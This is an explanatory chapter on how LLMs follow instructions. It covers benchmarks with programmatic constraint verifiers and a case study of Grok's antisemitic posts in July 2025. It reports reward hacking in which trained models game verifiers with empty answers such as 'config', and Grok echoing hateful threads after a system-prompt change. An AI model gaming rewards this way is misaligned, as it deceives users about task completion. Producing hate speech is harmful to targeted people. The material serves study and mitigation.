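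Whether the files help is less clear. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 real tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. The agents worked with no file, the developers' file, or a model-generated one. A task counted as solved if the new code passed a set of tests. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated ones lowered it by 2, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Generated files raised costs by more than 20% on average, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

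The agents did act on what the files said. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise they almost never used it. Agents given a file also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. The project overview that most files contain didn't help. Agents with an overview took about as many steps to find the relevant code as agents without one, presumably because they can find it by looking through the project themselves. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, took extra steps to search for the file and read it when its text was already in the prompt.

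Passing tests is also a narrow measure of success, because code may pass without using the tool or naming style that a file specifies. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to write down only what the agent can't learn from the project itself, such as unusual conventions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness on three Python projects, though the experiment was too small to rule out a gain of up to 10 or 15 points. Supplying only selected parts of the files did reduce how often agents needlessly ran the full set of tests.

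The same file can have different effects in different agents because their software loads it differently. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, Codex joins all the AGENTS.md files from the project's main folder down to the one it is working in, with the most specific last. Mistral's agent puts the main file in the prompt at the start, but adds a subfolder's file only when it reads something in that folder. A rule in a subfolder may therefore be in one agent's prompt from the start but enter another's only partway through a task.

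## Instructions that a program can check, and several at once

A short program can check whether an answer has exactly 50 words, but not whether the answer is good. In 2023 Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues built IFEval, a test made entirely of conditions that programs can check, which researchers call constraints. Developers later used the same checks as a training reward, and some models learned to pass them with answers that were otherwise useless. Requests with several constraints are harder to satisfy, because a model that usually meets each one may still rarely meet them all.

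### How a verifier works

IFEval has 541 prompts. Each is an ordinary request with one to three constraints added, drawn from 25 types such as a word count, a required keyword or a layout. Every type has a verifier, a program that returns 1 if the answer meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the online shop asks for a reply to a customer whose refund is late, and the reply must have exactly three sentences and include the word "Friday". One verifier splits the reply after every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark and checks that there are three pieces. The other searches for the word. Neither verifier uses the customer's message, so the reply "Friday. Friday. Friday." passes both.

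Verifiers give the same verdict every time, unlike LLM judges, but they apply their rules literally. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, reviewed about 56,000 failures recorded by an early version of her own verifiers and disputed 10% of them. Some models had written an essay without the letter j but failed because they added a note that named the letter they had avoided. The program also counted extra sentences in numbered lists because of the full stop after each number. She later graded only the text that a model marked as its final answer, which removed most of these errors.

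IFEval no longer separates the leading models, because they all score close to 100%. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) note that even some models with fewer than 10 billion weights score above 80%. High scores are also little evidence of how well a model follows constraints outside the 25 types. Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues found in 2025 that models had overfitted to those types, and they published IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 new types. One type requires the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next, and another requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. The training constraints released with IFBench differ from the ones in the test, so a good score should reflect a general skill. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran seven Gemma and Qwen models on IFBench without reasoning, and the models met every constraint on 28% to 51% of the prompts.

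### Verifiers as a training reward

A verifier can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. For an answer to a prompt with n constraints, the reward is the share that the answer meets:

r = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here each v is the 1 or 0 that a verifier returns. In a typical set-up, the model writes eight answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. The method resembles the last stage of InstructGPT's training, with programs in place of the reward model. This avoids the expense of having a person or language model judge the answers, but the reward doesn't depend on the request itself.

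Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, examined how this omission affects answers. They gave leading models the requests from IFBench with and without the constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then rated how well each answer dealt with the request, from 1 to 10. Without constraints, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a proper explanation, which was rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the rating fell to 2.00, although the verifier gave this answer full marks. All the models tested gave worse answers with constraints, and those that met the most constraints lost the most quality.

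That pattern alone doesn't show that training on verifiers is to blame. The results for OLMo 3, whose last training stage included verifier rewards, are more suggestive. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of published versions from before and after that stage, and in every pair the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. Because the stage included other tasks too, they also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained models on verifier rewards for constraints alone. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 with 8 billion. On average, the share of IFBench prompts on which a model met every constraint rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

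This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in ways that defeat the reward's purpose. When asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, one trained model wrote the four words with "!?!?" before each and defined none of them. When asked to explain a piece of Python code without using any word more than five times, it answered "config".

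Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, since the judges rated answers against the request alone and a constraint can rule out the best answer. But this doesn't explain the whole drop, because even where a model had already met the constraints before training, its answers got worse by 1.26 points on average. For the Python request, the untrained model met the constraint with an accurate three-sentence summary, which was rated 7, while the trained model's answer, "config", was rated 1. A shorter answer has fewer chances to break a rule about words. For constraints of that type, answers became much shorter and quality fell most.

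### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. The aim is an answer that is probable given both the request and the constraints:

p(answer | request, constraints) = p(constraints | answer, request) × p(answer | request) / p(constraints | request)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

log p(constraints | answer, request) + log p(answer | request)

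The verifiers stand in for the first term, which is high when the answer meets the constraints. The second term measures how probable the answer would be if the model had received only the request. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" would be a very improbable reply to someone who wants an explanation, but a reward without the second term doesn't penalize it for that.

The obvious repair is to add the second term, log p(answer | request), to the reward. But this term is a sum over tokens, so it falls as an answer gets longer. Suppose a 400-token explanation averages −1.5 per token and an eight-token string of numbers averages −6 (made-up figures). The totals are −600 and −48, so the string of numbers scores higher. The researchers therefore used the average per token, which ranks the explanation higher. The average is a practical substitute for the sum that Bayes' rule strictly requires.

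Models can exploit the average as well. When the researchers paid a bonus that grew with it, the smallest Qwen3 model wrote long answers full of repeated phrases, because repetition is easy to predict. Their proposed correction, CALIF, instead rewards answers whose average falls within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The researchers compute the average for both answers as replies to the request alone. The constrained answer gives the lower limit and the unconstrained one the upper limit. The reward is then:

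- below the range, the verifier reward r
- within the range, r + 0.1, provided that r is above zero
- above the range, 0

Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.6, and three answers all meet the constraints (again with made-up figures). The string of numbers, at −6, gets 1.0, a real explanation at −1.0 gets 1.1, and a repetitive answer at −0.3 gets nothing. The 0.1 bonus is small, but because training compares answers to the same prompt, the bonus determines which of the answers that pass becomes more probable.

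The table gives results for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, without reasoning:

| Training | Constraints met | Quality (1 to 10) | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| With a bonus that grows with the average | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
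| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |

Across all five set-ups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality at 4.6. This was less than half of the gain from the verifier reward alone, though part of that larger gain came from answers like "config". On three other tests, which include requirements that a program can't check, models trained with CALIF beat the untrained ones in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on the verifier reward alone did so in 14.

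A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model was a poor alternative. When the penalty was strong enough to restore the quality of the answers, the small Qwen3 model met the constraints in only 23.0% of cases. Giving the bonus for a good rating from a larger language model worked better. The two models trained this way gave better answers than they did with CALIF but met somewhat fewer constraints. The quality comparison is biased towards the rated models, because the rating used the same instructions as the final evaluation. CALIF has the advantage of needing no judge, but it assumes that the original model already answers well, and the experiments included no models above 8 billion weights.

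Developers can also reward the model for fulfilling the request itself. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, created training tasks that ask for a document on a given topic. Much of the reward depends on an LLM judge's assessment of whether each section covers specified content, so a correctly formatted but empty document earns almost nothing. The paper reports much less reward hacking than with the training set released alongside IFBench. However, the reward again depends on an imperfect judge, which achieved an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotators.

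### The arithmetic of joint success

A reply that meets two of the shop's three conditions may still be unusable. For this reason researchers usually count a prompt as passed only if the answer meets every constraint. With k constraints, the score is a product:

pass = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

When a prompt's score is the product of its constraints' scores, each 0 or 1, failing one constraint fails the whole prompt. A model that meets each of k constraints independently with probability q passes the prompt with probability qᵏ. At 95% per constraint, it would pass 66% of prompts with eight constraints. To pass 90% of them, it would have to meet each constraint 98.7% of the time.

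Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation measures how success changes with the number of constraints in a prompt. Each prompt has 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. A typical task is to write a short essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program discards combinations that no answer could satisfy, such as a list of numbers together with a ban on digits. Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-5.5, answered about 4,500 prompts each.

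Models met individual constraints less often as lists grew longer, as they did with the 19 requirements in the study of the travel assistant. Averaged over models and constraints, the rate followed a simple formula:

q(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint thus lowers the rate for every constraint on the list by about 8% of its value. Vasileva fitted the formula to lists of one to eight constraints, and it predicted the average rates for nine to twelve within 0.2 percentage points. The next table compares the joint results with what independent failures would produce:

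| Constraints | Each one met, by the formula | All met, if independent | All met, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.8% | 0.08% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.5% | 0.00004% | 1.4% |

With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time. If failures were independent, models would meet all eight about 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸), but the measured rate was 5.7%, some 70 times higher. Vasileva nevertheless describes failures as nearly independent, so the discrepancy needs an explanation.

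Much of the gap between the measured pass rate and the one calculated from the pooled average comes from averaging over very different models. If one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another 2% of the time, their average is 41%. If failures are independent within each model, the first passes 17% of prompts with eight constraints and the second almost none, so their average pass rate is more than 8%. The real models differed almost as much. On prompts with eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of the constraints and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1%. Raising each of the 15 models' rates to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%, which is nearly 20 times the figure from the pooled average but only about a quarter of the measured rate.

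Differences in difficulty between constraints raise joint success only if easy constraints tend to appear together, so that some prompts are easy throughout. If every prompt gets a random mixture, the hard constraints on each list offset the easy ones. Easy constraints may have appeared together to some extent, since the program that removes impossible combinations rejected about 82% of the lists with eight constraints.

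Some faults break many constraints at once. An answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both a constraint on that number and one that requires the sentences' first letters to spell a word. On prompts that were possible to satisfy, about half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro were refusals, which are likely to break most of the constraints in a prompt. DeepSeek often didn't mark its final answer as instructed, so the verifiers graded its reasoning as well and tended to mark every constraint as failed.

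Vasileva's evidence that constraints are nearly independent is that failures on pairs of them were only weakly correlated within each model. The average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the two always fail together. Near-independence describes most pairs fairly well, but a list of eight constraints has 28 pairs, and weak correlations add up. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067 and every constraint a pass rate of 41%, the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated outcomes, would give about a 0.5% chance of passing all eight, compared with 0.08% if the constraints were independent.

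She also compared the rate at which all constraints were met together with the product of each constraint's overall pass rate. The measured rate was higher by 26 percentage points for a single constraint and by about one point for twelve. A single constraint involves no combination, so the product must have been too low for another reason, probably because the overall pass rates were averaged over long lists as well as short ones. The comparison is therefore not a clean test of whether constraints are met independently of each other.

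Xu and colleagues tested whether failures were independent within each model, so that differences between models couldn't distort the result. All 14 models did better than qᵏ, by an average of 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 60.5% of individual constraints on tasks with three. If its failures were independent, it would have passed 22% of those tasks, but it passed 31.6%. The researchers attribute this to some tasks making all their constraints hard to meet, so that failures cluster. Failures are therefore linked, but not strongly, and qᵏ underestimates how often a model meets every constraint in a task.

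### Which models manage the most constraints

The models in Vasileva's test differed both in how they began and in how quickly they declined. The last column of the table gives the number of constraints at which a model first passed fewer than half of the prompts:

| Model | Each met, of 1 | Each met, of 4 | Each met, of 8 | Each met, of 12 | Passes under half at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
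| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

Gemini's results show that doing well with one constraint doesn't guarantee doing well with many. The ranking also depends on how much each model could write. Most had a limit of 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.7 had 16,384 and ranked second. With the smaller limit, it ranked tenth. In a follow-up test with a larger limit, DeepSeek first passed fewer than half of the prompts at five constraints instead of three.

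Performance declined about twice as fast on constraints that govern the overall shape of a text, such as the number of words or paragraphs, as on those about particular words or letters. A model can obey a ban on one word by never writing it, but to reach an exact word count it has to keep track until the end, and it often missed by a small margin.

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having them check and revise their own answers raised the halfway point by about one constraint, and allowing five attempts at each prompt raised it by one or two. The five attempts gave only about two fifths of the gain expected if they had been independent, because a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again. Improving the success rate on each constraint would help more, since these rates are multiplied together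 and small improvements compound.

### Constraints added during a conversation

People often add conditions during a conversation. Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF to test whether models still meet the earlier ones at the end. Each of its 1,245 tasks with verifiers has 4 to 10 user messages and one to three constraints from IFBench. The opening message gives the first constraint, and later messages add any others. A language model played the user, and GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the assistant's replies. The researchers kept a task only if the model writing the replies met all the constraints in at least one of eight attempts at the final answer. Each tested model then received the conversation and wrote only the final answer.

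Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed fewer than half of the tasks. The table shows the share passed by eight of the 14 models:

| Model | 1 constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 28.8% |
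| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 20.8% | 12.1% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 19.5% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5% | 14.4% | 7.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% |

Many responses failed only narrowly. In one conversation, a user asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence became the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so it failed. Only the two Gemini models ever managed to write a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order, and they succeeded in 6 of 62 attempts.

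Models met individual constraints about as often on longer lists as on shorter ones, unlike in Vasileva's test. The filter may be part of the reason. It kept a task with three constraints only if a strong model could meet all three, which probably removed many of the hardest constraints from the longer lists.

Conversation length had no detectable effect. The estimated gain was half a percentage point per message, about as large as its margin of error. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as recent ones. This seems to conflict with Laban and Hayashi's finding that models do much worse when a task arrives in pieces, but their models had to continue from their own early, often mistaken attempts. In ComplexIF, a strong model had written the earlier replies. In the published poem example, those replies follow the rules, so they also serve as worked examples. Ten messages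 is still a short conversation, and accuracy does fall in the 50-message conversations of SEQUOR, a benchmark the researchers cite.

Reasoning before answering raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5 27B passed from 22.3% to 37.6%, and the share for the version with 9 billion weights from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B passed 12.7% at low reasoning effort and 23.1% at high effort. The Qwen models' answers grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000, counting the reasoning. The ranking in the table is hard to interpret because the Claude and Gemini models reasoned, GPT-OSS reasoned at medium effort, and the other open models didn't reason. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B would have come second.

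Another 1,471 tasks cover requirements that mostly need an LLM judge, such as keeping to a persona. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but tasks had almost seven on average, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 76.5% of tasks. The ranking differed somewhat from the one for constraints with verifiers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro came first. In one task, the system prompt limited the assistant's knowledge of social media trends to early 2023 and told it to acknowledge this, but Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently described the trends of June 2024.

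The scores on these tasks depend on the judge. Three models were given the same answers to judge. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of tasks on average, GPT-OSS 120B passed 64.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 61.2%. The judges ranked the models almost identically but often disagreed about single requirements, with agreement of only 0.53 to 0.64 after correcting for chance. A model's score from one judge therefore doesn't predict its score from another, and a small difference between two published scores may be due to the judges rather than the models.

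### Constraints on one part of an answer

Many real instructions apply to only part of an answer. A company might want a report with three sections, including a summary with two subsections, one of which is called "Highlights" and consists of one sentence that mentions "YoY" (year over year). A verifier that searches the whole report would accept "YoY" anywhere, even if the model had left out the summary. Mao and Chen examined 1,232 prompt templates from public software projects. Of the 606 that specified a structured format, 68% put at least one requirement inside another.

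Their test, IFHierBench, has 600 prompts with up to three levels of nesting. Its verifiers first locate the right part of the answer and then check only that part. If a section is missing, every constraint inside it fails. The table gives the share of prompts on which models met every constraint:

| Model | No nesting | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
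| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 48.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Prompt length may also contribute to the decline, since each level of nesting adds constraints and longer lists are harder to satisfy in full. GPT-5.5's results suggest that both nesting and length contribute. It met 95% of individual constraints without nesting and 60% with one level, a drop that the product rule can't explain. From one level to three, that rate didn't fall further, but the share of prompts passed still fell by 14 percentage points. The gaps between models are uncertain because GPT-5.5 and Claude reasoned at high effort, while the Gemma and Qwen models ran in a compressed form.

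The hardest constraint was writing an exact number of characters. GPT-5.5 met it 90% of the time, and Qwen3.6 met it 24% of the time. Mao and Chen suggest that models get little practice at this because IFEval has no verifier for it, which would be another sign that developers train for the tests they report.

LIFT-Bench, the test that accompanies Goldstein's training tasks, attaches constraints to the sections of a document. In one task, a section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times, while other sections have different rules. Some tasks have no outline, and their constraints apply to the whole document. Goldstein and colleagues tested newer models than the other studies did. A score of 1 means that a model met every constraint:

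| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The LIFT-Bench scores look much better than those on IFHierBench mainly because LIFT-Bench gives partial credit. Its scores are weighted averages over constraints, not the share of documents that meet every constraint. If a model met each of 40 constraints independently 96% of the time, only about one document in five would meet them all.

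All the large models did better when constraints applied to individual sections than when they applied to the whole document, even though the tasks with sections had far more constraints in total. An outline divides the constraints into short lists, each covering one section, while a constraint on the whole document has to be met together with all the others. The small GPT-5 nano did worse with sections, perhaps because it couldn't handle the total number of constraints. Each increase in the density of constraints elsewhere in the document lowered its score on a section by 5.5%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3.

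## Three sentences in Grok's system prompt, July 2025

Tests with verifiers measure how often models fail to follow instructions. But when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a series of antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI said it had done so because it followed three sentences in its system prompt. People on X, Musk's social network, can get a public reply from Grok by writing "@grok" in a post. The model then receives xAI's system prompt and posts from the thread as one sequence of tokens.

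### Sixteen hours on X

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Within days the company changed the published part of Grok's system prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that the new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate.

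At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the software that prepares Grok's input. Antisemitic replies from Grok spread on X the next day. According to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), Grok repeatedly used the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames, and explained what it meant when users asked. It also praised Hitler more than once, and in other posts it called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a 1992 video game. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress later complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

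xAI switched the replies off at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, a little over 16 hours after the update. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July the company apologised and published a technical account.

### How xAI found the three sentences

The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's statement. The company blamed outdated code, which the update had set running again and which added eleven old instructions to Grok's prompt. Some were harmless, such as the one to reply in the language of the post. xAI's staff removed lines, tested again, and named three as the cause:

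- Grok is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them.
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and not repeat what the post already contains.

xAI attributed most of the damage to the three lines together. It wrote that they led Grok to set aside its core values and voice unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user, which fits the third line best. It gave no separate effect for the first, though a model with that instruction has one reason fewer to hold back.

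The company singled out only the line about tone. Grok normally answers the posts in a thread, but this line also told it to match their tone. In a thread about baseball, that produces a relaxed reply about baseball. If three people have just mocked a Jewish surname, the reply that best matches their tone is another insult. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, and its next reply matches that too. Camassa and Shiller showed that earlier replies can override an instruction, and here an instruction strengthened their influence. The ban on repeating the post may have made matters worse, because Grok had to add something new to what the others had written.

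xAI's method was ablation, applied to a prompt instead of to training. A developer collects threads that led to bad replies, has the model answer them with the full prompt, then deletes one line and runs them again. Suppose 100 such threads give these results (made-up numbers, since xAI published none):

| Prompt | Hateful replies |
| --- | --- |
| All eleven lines | 30 |
| Without the line about tone | 6 |
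| Without the line about engaging replies | 12 |
| Without the line about offending people | 14 |
| Without the line about the post's language | 30 |
| Without any of the eleven | 1 |

The three deletions prevent 24, 18 and 16 hateful replies. These add up to 58, but there were only 30 to prevent, so the lines do most of their harm in combination. Single deletions can also miss a fault that either of two lines is enough to cause. Deleting one changes nothing, so a developer who tests lines one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither line causes it. Testing every combination of eleven lines would take 2,048 prompts (2^11), but there are only 55 pairs, and a developer can also add each line on its own to a clean prompt.

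### What outsiders could check

xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts because of an earlier incident. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, an unauthorised change to the prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In an example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics. As VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports, xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process. It promised more checks and put its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change.

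This record was little help in July. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published history, which xAI updated by hand, doesn't contain the sentence about offending people. Other code could have added the sentence to the published prompt later, so its absence doesn't contradict xAI, but outsiders have only xAI's account of what Grok received. One of the other old lines has some independent support, because Newsday quoted an instruction to be "extremely skeptical" from the prompts that xAI published in May.

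Outsiders could read Grok's posts, compare successive versions of the published prompt, and test Grok themselves. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the Times found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, though Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. Outsiders could not run such a test on the eleven old lines, because xAI had deleted them before disclosing them. They also could not see the complete input behind a reply, the results of the ablations, or whether xAI had recently changed the model's weights.

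xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the underlying model is hard to assess. In its favour, the blogger thezvi wrote in *No, Grok, No* that by all reports the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public one did not. But a model's weights determine how it responds to a sentence in its prompt. thezvi was very confident that the published line about politically incorrect claims would not have caused similar behaviour in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Solomon Messing of New York University, interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. Both gave these opinions before 12 July, so neither was judging the three sentences that xAI later named.

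Some of Grok's posts also don't fit the account well. On 5 July, two days before the update, Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* mentions Nazi references in replies to people who hadn't prompted them. An instruction to match the tone of a thread wouldn't explain those replies, but they are weaker evidence than the 5 July post because users can hide invisible instructions in a post, as thezvi warns.

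Other changes may have contributed. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that two days earlier xAI had removed lines about treating X posts and search results with caution. Without those lines, the prompt did less to keep Grok from adopting the tone of a thread. The revised prompt xAI published afterwards told Grok to assume bias in the views of X users as well as the media, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. It still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them. The three old sentences probably explain why Grok suddenly got much worse on 8 July, but they can't explain all of its antisemitic posts.

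### Two instructions of equal authority

The old lines also told Grok to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality". In most threads it could be neutral and still match the tone. In a hateful one it had to choose, and none of the eleven lines ranked one instruction above the other. A system prompt applies to every conversation, so sentences that look compatible to their author can conflict in a thread the author never imagined. (Conflicts between sources of different rank, such as a developer and a user, are the subject of the next section.)

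*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle outright contradictions. It started from 100 requests, each with six kinds of constraint, and added a constraint that contradicted an existing one. For example, one email had to have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. This produced 864 requests with a single conflict. The better models were good at detecting whether a request contained a conflict, with an average F1 of 87.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 84.9% for GPT-4o. But when GPT-4o was simply given a request with one or two conflicts, it answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models at this, alerted the user in 45% of cases.

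The researchers then added an instruction to look for conflicts and ask the user about them. The table gives percentages for 100 requests with one conflict and 100 without any:

| Model | Conflict not mentioned | Not mentioned, with the instruction | Needless questions, with the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 4 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 4 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 18 | 28 |
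| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93 | 16 | 22 |

The added instruction worked as He and colleagues intended on requests with a conflict, but it also made models question many requests that had none. These models are old, and newer ones may strike a better balance.

In the three kinds of conflict that He and colleagues examined for the effect of position, models more often followed the later constraint. xAI wrote that its software "appended" the old lines. If they came at the end of the prompt, their position may have made Grok more likely to follow them over the current instructions.

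Conflicts between instructions about character and values are harder to recognise than contradictory word counts. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed personas in one system prompt, with equal standing and no rule for choosing between them. There were eight pairs, such as a bold risk-taker and a cautious risk-avoider. Each pair came with 20 tasks, ten designed to favour each persona. One task was to say whether to bet a day's income on a horse race.

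When the researchers asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. While doing the tasks, they mentioned no tension in 50% of responses and called the personas incompatible in only 7%. The prompts may have encouraged this silence, since most told the model to answer as a single person, and someone playing a role seldom comments on the instructions for it.

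The model sided with one persona in 45% of responses, blended the two in 30%, presented them separately in 23% and refused in 2%. An LLM judge classified the responses and found that 35% of the blended answers leaned towards one persona. A second judge found a lean in 54% of the answers it considered blended, so the exact share is uncertain. Some leanings were consistent, though. When the prompt included both an exacting analyst and a plain-speaking explainer, the model almost never sided with the analyst. A simple count of digits in the answers also showed a shift towards plain language.

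The order of the personas made little difference on average, unlike the order of the constraints in ConInstruct. The way the prompt combined the personas mattered much more. Changing it altered how the model handled the conflict in about 28% of responses, compared with 3% for rewording alone. Models were more likely to favor one set of traits over the other when the prompt listed both sets without naming two personas. Most system prompts, including the old lines in Grok's, are lists of this kind.

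The developer needs to learn of a conflict before release. Telling the user about it wouldn't have solved xAI's problem, because people on X can't edit Grok's system prompt.

### Testing a changed sentence

A shop that retrains its refund classifier would usually test the new version on labelled messages held out of training and compare its score with the old version's. The test takes little time compared with the retraining. A new line in a prompt can take effect within minutes, so it is tempting to release it after trying it on only a few messages.

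xAI did have a procedure. According to its statement, it first tests a new model by itself, then connects it to the @grok software and tests the whole system, including how the prompt works with different kinds of X users. It didn't explain whether the update of 7 July went through those tests, or why they missed the fault if it did. An update to surrounding code can easily escape tests that developers run only for new models and edited prompts.

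The simplest check that would have caught the old lines is a program that compares the text Grok receives with the text xAI approved. It works without labelled examples and without interpreting the lines, and it could have raised an alarm at the first reply. Willison recommended that xAI publish its prompts automatically whenever they change, but that would have exposed the old lines only if the published text included everything the software adds.

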